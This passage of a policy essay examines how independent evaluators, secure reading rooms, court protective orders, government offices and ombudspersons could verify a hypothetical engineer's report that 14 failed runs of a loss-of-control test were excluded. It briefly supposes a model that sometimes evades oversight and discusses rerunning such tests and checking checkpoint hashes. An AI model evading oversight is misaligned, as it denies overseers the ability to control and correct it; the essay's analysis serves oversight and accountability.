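Capture is a more serious worry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is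 currently winning the race.

Amodei partly agrees, writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. That would address financial ties but not friendships, and the company could still end the arrangement. A law could prevent that by making access compulsory. It could also rotate evaluators every few years, as the nuclear rule does, although there may not yet be enough qualified people. California took a first step in September 2026 with laws that set up state systems for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with so few companies, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. That looks like the better choice for the engineer's case, because the regulator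 could act on what its own staff saw.

For a company, every evaluator with access is one more insider who could steal secrets or have a laptop hacked. Having evaluators work on company premises with company equipment reduces this risk. Managed access to the few things they rarely need, such as the weights themselves, would also reduce it. Critics of the access terms fear that evaluators will see too little or have to keep quiet about what they see. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a company veto, but EconoTimes notes that Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

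Some redaction is reasonable, since a public report could otherwise reveal harness code or a dangerous capability. But a company might call a result sensitive just because it is embarrassing. A fair rule would let it remove methods but never results, such as "14 failures in 50 runs", and would send the unredacted report to a regulator who could overrule the company's redactions.

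## How do secure reading rooms and read-in procedures work?

An inspector could count the 14 failures in an afternoon while a company employee scrolls through the log, but an expert might need several days alone with the records to find out whether a software fault caused them. This longer work suits a secure reading room, a controlled place where approved people may examine material but not take copies away. Each reader first goes through a read-in, where somebody approves them by name, briefs them on the material's secrets and has them promise in writing to protect the secrets.

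The best-documented civilian examples come from American lawsuits over software. One side often has to show the other its source code, and a judge issues a protective order limiting who may read it and how. AI companies have already opened reading rooms under such orders. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a court let The New York Times examine ChatGPT's source code, but only in a room with no internet connection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge in California adopted similar rules for a group of writers who wanted to see OpenAI's training data. Futurism called this the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view that data.

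### A visit from start to finish

Two documents from 2025 cover most of what happens on a visit. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025), which a magistrate judge signed that March, sets the terms for authors suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data* (2025) contains the terms that Anthropic agreed with another group of authors. A visit under these rules goes roughly like this:

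1. The authors' lawyers choose up to three outside experts to read OpenAI's code. They check each one for ties to OpenAI and its competitors, and sign a declaration that they found none.
2. The expert reads the protective order and signs a non-disclosure agreement. Anyone who deliberately breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.
3. The lawyers name the visitors and give at least five business days' notice. If they want extra software on the computer, they send it at least seven days ahead.
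4. At Anthropic, visitors show photo identification and sign a log of when they enter and leave. Phones, cameras and drives stay outside the room.
5. The visitors read and search the files on a computer with no connection to the internet. The company may watch them from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying.
6. They type notes on a computer that the company supplies. They may write down the names of files and functions but may not copy any code. At the end of the day they transfer the notes to a drive under supervision. Anthropic's lawyers are not supposed to read them.
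7. A visitor who needs a page for a court filing saves it in a print-request folder, with its location. The company has five business days to supply it or object. For OpenAI's code, the authors may print a reasonable number of pages but no more than 50 consecutive ones.
8. The authors' side keeps a log of who has read the code and what they printed. Within 60 days of the end of the case, it must return or destroy the material and certify that it has done so.

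A safety reviewer could still learn a lot within these limits. A note such as "run 18: failed, excluded, no reason given" contains no code, and a list of such notes could establish the engineer's claim. Under the New York order, a document that cites only file names and line numbers also falls into a less restricted class than the code itself, though only lawyers and approved experts may see it. That supports the case for pointers.

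### Conflict checks and limits on later work

Readers in a secure room can remember what they read even if they can't copy the files. Some algorithmic secrets fit into a few sentences, so choosing the readers carefully matters more than securing the room.

Under the New York order, an expert must never have worked for OpenAI, or worked or consulted for a direct competitor, and must not expect to do so later. "Direct competitor" covers any company that develops AI products to sell or offer to the public. The lawyers can still use an expert who fails this check, but they must first tell OpenAI who the expert is and why the check failed. OpenAI then has 10 days to ask the judge to reject the expert.

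In the newspapers' cases, the related *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) applies a similar check to companies' own lawyers. Each side may name up to five of these lawyers to read highly confidential documents, but none may have a job in which they could use the contents for competitive or editorial decisions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California publishes a template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Under it, a company receives the CV of the other side's expert and a list of the expert's clients from the past five years, and has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the company has to prove that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. An optional clause bars anyone who reads the secrets from working on patent applications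 on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

An AI reading room could similarly bar readers from doing related research at a rival lab. At the rate of progress that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, methods improve about eightfold in two years, and many of the secrets become outdated. But few independent experts would give up two years of the best-paid work in their field to read one log. The ban on past employment is just as much of a problem, since many of the people who can interpret a loss-of-control test learned how at an AI company. A regulator with its own permanent technical staff would avoid much of this problem.

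### What went wrong in the New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of copying millions of its articles. Its lawyers needed to find those articles in the training data. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops on which the newspapers could search for themselves, and the judge agreed.

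Most of the public detail about what followed comes from the plaintiffs. In July 2026 the Times and other publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI for obstructing them. They describe nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week of the inspection. They say OpenAI refused to install some of the software they had supplied and shut down searches that were still running.

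The publishers stored their programs and search results on virtual machines, software-based computers that OpenAI's staff could change. That November, OpenAI's engineers erased this material from one of the machines. The Times said its team had spent more than 150 hours collecting it, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI recovered most of it, but without the folder structure and file names, so the publishers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) describes the erasure as accidental and reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI disputed the Times's account.

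The publishers then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run for them. They say that in April 2026 an OpenAI witness admitted under oath that the company already had the kind of search tools it had told the court it lacked. The judge had ordered this second round of questioning after finding that OpenAI's objections and the witness's answers had frustrated the first.

A dispute over ChatGPT's conversation logs went no better. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs. OpenAI delivered them that December with more than 19 billion redactions, and the judge called them unusable. A more readable version arrived a week before the deadline for gathering evidence.

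OpenAI rejects the accusations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026), OpenAI said in its August reply that it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on the process. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI considers the disputed conduct routine in a case this size. That may be true, but it would still be bad news for a safety reviewer, because the publishers had experienced lawyers, paid experts and a judge who held repeated hearings, and after two years they were still arguing about what OpenAI could search.

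### Government secure facilities

Some AI evidence may be a government secret as well as a company one. For example, a test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may include classified answers. Reviewers would then probably need a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that a government official has accredited as meeting standards for walls, doors, alarms, soundproofing and stray electronic signals. Visitors leave their phones outside, as they do in civilian reading rooms.

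Readers need their own approval, even in an accredited room. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 set three conditions for reading classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, the person must have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and the person must need the information for official work. Someone who already holds the information decides whether the person needs it. For the most closely guarded programmes, the agency in charge usually keeps a list of names, approves each addition, and briefs the new reader on what is secret and how to handle it. When the work ends, the agency "reads out" the person, who must still keep the secrets.

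An investigator may therefore need permission from the agency under investigation. Courts rarely overrule a refusal, because the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a security clearance. Arguments over who may read a document can also delay a report for months, as happened with a classified complaint that reached Congress in 2026.

The harness code in the engineer's log is a company secret and probably not a government one, so a security clearance alone would not entitle an official to read it. An AI reading room could copy the government's physical security, but the courts have a better rule for approving readers. Under the San Francisco template, the owner of the secret has to object by a deadline and persuade a judge to keep a reader out.

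### Querying the model and rerunning the test

Reviewers can't settle every safety claim by reading documents. If a company says that a software fault spoiled the 14 runs, the surest check is to fix the fault and run the test again. If a whistleblower says that a model gives workable instructions for a weapon, a reviewer has to see the model's answers. Reviewers can't do either on the computers in source-code rooms, because those computers aren't connected to anything.

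A company could add a terminal with a private line to the server that runs the model. The line would carry the reviewer's questions to the model and its replies back, while the weights stayed on the server. Fifty runs of 100,000 words each would produce about 30 megabytes of text, while a 2-terabyte checkpoint of the weights is nearly 70,000 times as large.

A rival could still use a large collection of replies to train a model that imitates the original. Keeping the transcripts in the room removes most of that risk. The expert can also read evidence there that is too dangerous to send to an official, such as the weapon instructions.

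The reviewer needs the model version that the company tested. A public product may have filters that the February checkpoint lacked. It may also hide the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers, which a reviewer checking for deception would want to read.

To rerun the loss-of-control test, company staff would load the checkpoint and harness, and the reviewer would copy the settings from the log and watch each run. They should first hash the checkpoint and compare the hash with one from the time of the original test. Otherwise the company could substitute a later, better-behaved model, and a passing result would be much weaker evidence.

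Fifty reruns should be enough for a clear answer. If the model fails 28% of the time, there is about a 95% chance that it will fail between 8 and 20 of them, and about a one in 14 million chance that it will fail none. If a fault caused the original failures and somebody has since fixed it, the model should fail almost none. Three or four failures would be harder to interpret. They would suggest that the model sometimes evades oversight, but much less often than the engineer believed.

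### When the company controls the room

The company usually supplies the room, the computer and the search tools, and has a say in who comes in, so it can slow a review without refusing one. Under the Anthropic protocol, the company has five business days to object to a print request, and the two sides then have three more to discuss the objection before the reviewers can go to the judge. A dispute over one page can therefore take eight business days to reach a judge, which is too long if the model is due for release next week. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents*, a practitioner's guide, says that source-code orders have been getting more restrictive.

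One remedy is to place the computer with an independent agent, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* requires. The court chooses the agent if the parties can't agree. Nobody from the company that owns the code may use the computer again while the parties are gathering evidence. A rule like that would have kept OpenAI's engineers away from the publishers' search results. One weakness of Delaware's standard is that nobody may print anything without the owner's agreement.

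A neutral host would work well for test logs, but storing a checkpoint there would create a second full copy of the weights to guard. The logs should probably go to the host, while the model runs on the company's own servers.

Deadlines help if the company loses something by missing one. In the San Francisco template, lawyers may show the secrets to an expert if the company has not objected within 14 days. A company that fails to defend a confidentiality label in time loses the label. Losing all protection would be too harsh a penalty for harness code, but if the company misses a deadline, a regulator could let the expert read the code on screen, or postpone the model's release by a day for each day of delay.

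Reviewers should also choose their own searches and samples. The News Plaintiffs say OpenAI replaced more than a million of the 20 million logs in the agreed sample because it had deleted the originals, and replaced another 731,402 after a processing error. A reviewer can test a search tool by looking for something that must be there, such as one of the 36 runs behind the published result. If the tool misses that run, the reviewer has no reason to trust it when it finds nothing for the other 14.

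Reviewers can't test a tool if the company never tells them it exists. The publishers got their fullest account of OpenAI's search tools by questioning a witness under oath, so reviewers need to be able to question engineers as well as read files. A whistleblower can also help, at almost no risk to the company's secrets. The engineer could add one sentence to the report disclosing that the evaluation team has a dashboard listing every run, and the reviewer would know to ask for it.

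The reviewer's searches could expose the engineer, though, because a company that supplies the computer can record what visitors open. As in an on-site inspection, the reviewer should look through the records of several tests instead of going straight to one folder. A neutral host could keep the search log sealed unless someone had evidence of copying.

Some disputes will still need a neutral party to settle them, and judges do not always side with the reviewers. eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014) describes a court that rejected as arbitrary Apple's proposal to treat printing more than 30 pages as excessive and to cap the total at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc* describes a 2013 ruling that let Apple ban reviewers' phones and require them to take notes on an encrypted computer supplied by Apple.

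Rulings like these can take weeks. For urgent safety claims, a regulator could appoint a technical referee in advance, who would have two days to decide whether to admit an expert or allow a search. The company could still appeal to a court, but the review would continue during the appeal. The referee could allow searches fairly freely, because the results stay in the room, but should be more careful about admitting people, because they leave each evening with what they have learned.

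## Should reports go to a government office cleared for secrets?

The United States has not decided which agency should arrange an inspection or a reading room. The engineer with the 14 dropped failures could write to California's Attorney General, a congressional committee or a federal department, but none of those offices was designed to read AI test logs. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI want the government to choose one office and tell AI company staff where to find it.

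### The proposal for a designated office

LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office that receives reports, processes them and perhaps responds. The main benefit would be convenience, because employees would have an obvious place to go. Federal laws on railway and trucking safety already direct agencies to set up similar processes.

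An office could also reassure companies, because their trade secrets would go to people with the equipment and experience to protect them. LawAI adds that this would work best if the law protected only reports made to the office, which is the most disputed part of the idea.

Bullock and Arnold (2025) made a similar case to California in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments for the state's advisers. They expected that without set procedures there would be no clear chain of command for processing a report, sharing it securely and acting on it, so important information might go unused. SB 53 later made the Attorney General a recipient of reports but did not create a specialised office.

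### What the office would need

The office needs to understand the reports it receives as well as keep them secure. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends that every recipient have technical AI experts or ready access to them. Without such help, an official might accept the explanation if the engineer's company blamed a software fault for the 14 failures.

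The staff also need vetting, though not always a security clearance, since most reports would probably involve company secrets and not government ones. To protect company secrets, the office needs background checks, limits on staff leaving for a rival company, and computers that outsiders can't reach. Requiring a clearance for every post would make hiring harder, because with few exceptions only US citizens can hold one, and Ganz and Koch note that non-citizens make up a large part of the AI workforce.

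The office could receive reports through a two-way inbox like the EU tool's, and ask for more than a pointer only once it could store the material safely. Ganz and Koch also want fixed deadlines like the EU's, and want recipients to publish anonymised figures on the number of reports, their outcomes and the time each took. Employees could then check whether the office acts on reports before they risk sending one.

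Finally, someone must have the power to act on the report. Ganz and Koch consider an agency with that power as important as the legal protections. An office that can't demand records or delay a release needs a quick way to refer the report to one that can, preferably by passing on a pointer to the files and leaving the files where they are.

Staffing the office would not cost much. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates the full cost of a technical expert in government at about $350,000 a year, so ten would cost about $3.5 million.

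### Comparing the candidates

No existing American office meets all these requirements.

| Recipient | Technical AI skill | Channel for AI company staff | Deadline to respond | Power over an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Strong, but few people | None listed | None | None |
| Commerce's export-control bureau | Could borrow CAISI's | Tips about export violations | None | Can restrict exports, including access to models |
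| Inspectors general | Varies | Hotlines, for complaints about their own agency | 14 days to assess an urgent intelligence complaint | Only over government contracts |
| Congressional committees | Limited | Varies by committee | None | Can subpoena and publicise |
| California's Attorney General | SB 53 requires none | Yes | None | Can subpoena and seek penalties |
| EU AI Office | Can appoint independent experts | Dedicated anonymous tool | 7 days, then 3 months | Can fine, restrict or recall |

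CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, is now officially the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* (NIST). The new name follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in November in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most writing about the centre still uses the old name.

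According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, many people think CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the AI companies nor the rest of the government has to listen to it. Its budget is about $15 million, which would pay for about 42 experts at $350,000 each and leave no money for computers. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $84 million for the work the administration's AI Action Plan already gives it, and that work does not include handling whistleblower reports. The UK's equivalent has more than three times the staff.

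CAISI could borrow people with clearances from agencies on the taskforce it leads. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense and Energy departments and the National Security Agency (NSA) among the members. But CAISI has little protection from the White House, which removed a former Anthropic researcher from CAISI's leadership in April 2026 after four days. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of this order in a letter to two White House officials. CAISI's website has an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June, so the ban either had exceptions or did not last.

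CAISI's relationship with the companies is probably a bigger obstacle. Its parent agency, NIST, calls it the industry's primary point of contact in government, and CAISI tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. A company could end its agreement if it learned that its staff were reporting it to CAISI.

LawAI suggested the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. President Biden's 2023 executive order had assigned the bureau to collect information from AI developers, and LawAI thought it a natural choice if those reporting rules continued. But *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department still has real power, and in June 2026 it used export controls to block two Anthropic models. Transformer describes that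 decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, with CAISI only peripherally involved. An employee might reasonably worry that officials there would weigh the politics of a report before assessing its technical content.

Inspectors general investigate their own government agency and its contractors, so they could not take the engineer's complaint unless it involved a government contract. They could take a complaint that CAISI staff had ignored a warning, for example. Their jobs have become less secure. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, and *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

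A congressional committee can question witnesses under oath in private, but it can't order a company to delay a release. Both parties have seats, which makes a report harder to suppress, though the majority usually decides whether to investigate.

The engineer's best option is still California's Attorney General. The office's weakness is its lack of technical skill, but SB 53 lets the Attorney General share a report with the federal government, so the state could ask CAISI to lend it someone who can read the log.

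### What the June 2026 executive order adds

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the NSA and other agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise a licensing requirement.

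This could give a whistleblower office the officials it needs, who have clearances and also know what a dangerous model looks like. The order also requires agencies to protect the confidentiality and intellectual property of the models they examine. But it does not create a channel for reports from company staff. The clearinghouse it sets up is only for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The benchmarks cover only hacking, so they would not include the engineer's loss-of-control test.

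Staff may still need to report problems with the process itself. For example, a company might give the NSA a weakened copy of its model to stay below the threshold. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, so the federal trade secret immunity should cover an employee who suspects this and gives an official the details in confidence. The order does not name an official to receive such a report.

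Secrecy would also make the report harder to write. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that agencies will share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so an employee may not know what score the model got or where the threshold lies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. A whistleblower office that stored complete logs in the same systems would make those systems a more attractive target.

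### One protected channel or several

The argument for a single channel is that each additional recipient could leak secrets. If five offices each had a copy of a file and a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be almost 10% (1 − 0.98^5). A single channel would also stop an employee from choosing the least careful recipient. LawAI offers the restriction as an option for lawmakers if companies fear that broader protection would expose their trade secrets.

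When a law lets staff choose among five offices, they can send the file to just one, and the risk then depends on how careful that office is. If they send only a pointer to the file, having more officials read the pointer adds little risk to the company's secrets, though it may still threaten the whistleblower's anonymity.

If the office is the only permitted channel, a whistleblower has nowhere else to go when it is slow, too close to the industry, or itself the subject of the complaint. Suppose it mishandles 30% of valid reports. If a second office had the same error rate and its mistakes were independent, both offices would mishandle only 9% of valid reports sent to both. Two federal agencies wouldn't be fully independent because the same White House can put pressure on both, which is a reason to include a state official or members of Congress.

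Ganz and Koch take this side. They would protect reports to attorneys general, state and federal agencies, law enforcement and members of Congress, but they do not recommend protecting public disclosure, which they say would be unprecedented in the United States. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act also has a broad list of recipients, including most federal regulators and law enforcement agencies as well as Congress, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*.

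Lawmakers could let staff tell any official on the list where the evidence is, but allow only one properly equipped office to receive logs or code. The other officials would ask that office to examine the files. If it did nothing for 30 days, a second equipped office would take over. Deciding who controls that handover is difficult, because an official who wants to block a complaint could use it to do so.

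### The complaint about the Director of National Intelligence

US intelligence staff already work under a system close to an exclusive channel. An employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to the Intelligence Community Inspector General, who assesses it before it goes to Congress. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still contact the congressional intelligence committees directly. But the employee must first get and follow secure-handling directions from the Director of National Intelligence, according to the director's office.

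In 2025 an employee used this process to complain about the director, Tulsi Gabbard. The employee alleged that Gabbard had restricted the distribution of an intelligence report for political purposes, and that an intelligence agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The dates below come mainly from a chronology by Whistleblower Aid (2026), the nonprofit representing the employee, and from *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026), which reported the inspector general's account.

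| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| 21 May | The employee completes the filing with highly classified evidence |
| 6 June | The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, informs the employee that the allegations would be urgent if true but that their credibility is unclear. The employee asks for Gabbard's directions the same day |
| 9 June | After new evidence, Johnson finds the claim of political restriction not credible and still cannot assess the claim about the unreported crime |
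| June to December | The inspector general's office asks for the directions at least monthly |
| December | Christopher Fox, the new inspector general, raises the matter with Gabbard |
| 2–3 February 2026 | Fox writes to Congress, and eight senior members begin to see a redacted copy |
| 24 February | Two senior Democrats write that the employee still has no directions |

Congress therefore did not see the complaint until about eight months after the employee asked to send it. Members had to return it after reading it and could not take notes.

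Gabbard's office denies wrongdoing, and a spokesperson said every action was within Gabbard's legal authority, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint* (2026). The Associated Press reported that Gabbard wrote that the matter had seemed closed once Johnson found the complaint not credible, and that the outstanding request came to light only in December. Fox gave other reasons for the delay, including the complexity of the classified material, a government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*.

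Whistleblower Aid accuses Gabbard of deliberately obstructing the employee. *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, called the delay an attempt to bury the complaint and said the law allows 21 days. Gabbard's lawyer replied to Whistleblower Aid that the law sets no deadline for security directions when the inspector general has not found a complaint credible. Whistleblower Aid conceded that this might be "technically correct" but argued that nobody could reasonably think the time was unlimited.

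Outsiders can't judge whether the allegations were true. The Republican chairs of both committees rejected them, and Fox wrote that a similar complaint today would probably not count as urgent. But Fox had been an aide in Gabbard's office, and Gabbard had also placed an adviser in the inspector general's office in May 2025. Senior Democrats condemned the placement in *Senior Congressional Intelligence & Defense Leaders Press DNI Gabbard Over Illegal Interference* (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). Gabbard's press secretary said the adviser had found evidence that the inspector general's office was politicised.

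The employee's lawyer offered the committees an unclassified briefing on 9 February (Whistleblower Aid, 2026). Gabbard's general counsel warned that the lawyer or the employee could face criminal charges if classified details slipped out. Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote on 24 February that Gabbard's office had also refused to show them the underlying intelligence report, citing executive privilege (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The chairs' rejection had already made further action unlikely, according to Klepper. A later letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2026) shows that an acting director had replaced Gabbard by late June.

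Even if Gabbard's account is accurate, the process was seriously flawed because the person accused controlled a step that the complaint had to pass through, and the law set no deadline for that step. An AI reporting office could avoid this by publishing its secure delivery procedure in advance, so that nobody has to ask for it. If a complaint concerned the head of the office, an official outside it would take over automatically.

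The two sides also disagree about who made the complaint so hard to pass on. Gabbard's lawyer says the employee put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. Whistleblower Aid says the employee kept such material out of the original page and added it only when investigators asked. On either account, the classified material made the complaint harder to pass on, so an AI office should keep the short report and the sensitive evidence in separate documents. The report can then go to Congress or a state official while the evidence stays in a secure room.

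### If the government classifies AI research

The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that someone produces for it. Most AI companies' research falls outside that rule, so reading the engineer's log does not yet require a security clearance. The classified benchmarks could change this for some test results. A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would also let companies volunteer for classified evaluations of other dangers, including chemical and biological ones.

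If the government ran the loss-of-control test under such an agreement and classified the log, the engineer's lawyer could not read it without a clearance and official approval. California's Attorney General might have nobody cleared to see it, and the EU AI Office could not have it without the US government's permission. The trade secret immunity would not excuse an unauthorised disclosure of classified information. The engineer could report the log's contents only to the agency that ran the test, its inspector general and some members of Congress, much like the intelligence employee in 2025.

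Fewer people would notice problems, too, because non-citizens would usually lose access to the work. The six people who could open the log folder might become three. An official could also still hide an embarrassing result by classifying it. The rules forbid classifying information to conceal a violation of law or avoid embarrassment, but an employee who thinks an official has broken them can't simply ignore the classification.

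Some evidence should still be classified, such as a model's working instructions for a nuclear weapon. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, War or State department. The Energy Department has national security resources that a cleared whistleblower office could use. But the move might lead CAISI to classify more of its work.

The classification rules offer a partial solution, because officials must mark which parts of a document are secret. They could classify the test's tasks and the model's answers but leave the number of runs and failures unclassified. The engineer could still write "14 failures in 50 runs" to the Attorney General. The agency should decide what to classify before a test begins, because afterwards the result may embarrass the officials making that decision.

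## Can an ombudsperson, a lawyer or an outside evaluator receive reports?

AIWI cites a 2021 SEC report in which three-quarters of whistleblowers who received awards had first raised the problem inside their own organisations. The engineer with the 14 dropped failures may also want to talk to somebody before writing to the Attorney General. An ombudsperson could listen and give advice, and a lawyer could take the report to an official without naming the engineer. An outside evaluator could read the log and judge whether the failures matter, but an employee who talks to an evaluator may risk their job.

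### What an ombudsperson can do

An ombudsperson is someone outside the normal chain of command who hears complaints. The International Ombudsman Association, a professional body, bases its standards on four principles:

- **Independence:** the ombudsperson does not answer to the managers whom staff complain about.
- **Impartiality:** the ombudsperson takes neither the employee's side nor the company's.
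- **Confidentiality:** the ombudsperson reveals nothing about a visitor without permission, unless there is an imminent risk of serious harm.
- **Informality:** the ombudsperson does not run formal investigations, keep official records or make binding decisions.

An ombudsperson could explain the engineer's options or ask the head of testing how teams normally record excluded runs. With the engineer's permission, the ombudsperson could also take the concern to the board without saying who raised it.

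Reporting informally to an ombudsperson carries legal risks. Under the profession's standards, telling an ombudsperson does not count as telling the company, so the company could later argue that it had no reason to expect a lawsuit and no duty to keep the logs. SB 53 might not protect the conversation, because an ombudsperson may be neither a manager nor a colleague with the power to investigate. A court might also order the ombudsperson to testify. In *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas* (1997), a federal appeals court refused to recognise a legal privilege for conversations with an aircraft maker's ombudsman.

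An ombudsperson's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. At a company, the employer usually does all three. The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government departments, has much more protection. The Crown appoints the ombudsman, the salary does not depend on an annual vote, and the government cannot dismiss the ombudsman for misconduct unless both Houses of Parliament request it. An AI company could copy some of this with a fixed five-year term, a budget set in advance, and a rule that only independent directors can end the appointment early.

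The Parliamentary Ombudsman can also demand documents and question witnesses, which a company ombudsperson normally cannot. If a manager blamed a software fault for the 14 failures, an investigator could check the log, but a company ombudsperson would have to rely on the manager's account. However, an investigator can't promise the same confidentiality, because a fair investigation has to let the accused respond, and it creates records that a court may later demand. The engineer might therefore want to talk to an adviser before going to an investigator. Even the Parliamentary Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy, so only somebody with further powers could stop a release.

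### The UK intelligence agencies' staff counsellor

British intelligence officers commit a crime if they disclose secrets without authority, so it is hard for them to ask an outsider for advice. In 1987 Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher appointed Philip Woodfield, a retired senior civil servant, as the first staff counsellor for the intelligence agencies. Staff can go to the counsellor with concerns about their work that their managers have not been able to settle.

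The counsellor is external to the agencies but can lawfully hear secret information. Thatcher announced that the counsellor would have access to all relevant documents and to managers at every level. The counsellor has only an advisory role, making recommendations to the head of the agency and reporting at least once a year to the prime minister and the ministers responsible for the agencies.

This model would suit the engineer's case well. The engineer could tell an AI staff counsellor which folder holds the log, and the counsellor could read it on a company computer. The engineer would not have to redact anything or decide which details were secret, and no file would leave the company.

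There is little public evidence of how well the counsellor works, and at least one person with a serious concern chose not to consult them. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. She later told the BBC that going to the staff counsellor did not seem likely to have any practical effect. Her doubt was reasonable, since the counsellor reported to a prime minister who supported the war. Prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in 2004.

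An ineffective counsellor could also leave staff worse off than no counsellor at all. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave secret documents to a newspaper and wanted to argue in court that the disclosure was in the public interest. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords ruled that the law allowed no such defence. It found this compatible with free expression partly because staff could raise concerns through authorised routes, including the counsellor. An AI company could similarly cite its ombudsperson to justify dismissing someone who reported elsewhere. Any company with such an office should therefore promise in writing that staff may go straight to a public authority.

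The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 later created a recipient with stronger powers, a commissioner who oversees surveillance and must be a current or former senior judge. The commissioner can demand documents, and people who disclose information to help with that oversight do not breach a duty of confidence.

### How NASA collects reports from pilots

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects confidentiality differently, by removing identities before it shares its findings. It grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

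The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead, because it had no power to punish pilots. The FAA still funds the system.

A report goes through these steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened. Their name and contact details go on a separate identification strip.
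2. At least two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within three working days.
3. If there is an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it, without naming the person who reported it.
4. An analyst may phone that person to clear up details.
5. NASA returns the identification strip with a date stamp, as proof of the report, and keeps no copy.
6. Analysts remove the names of people and organisations, and remove or blur dates and other details that could identify someone.
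7. NASA adds selected reports to a public database and destroys the originals.

NASA has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. It says the system has never exposed the identity of someone who reported.

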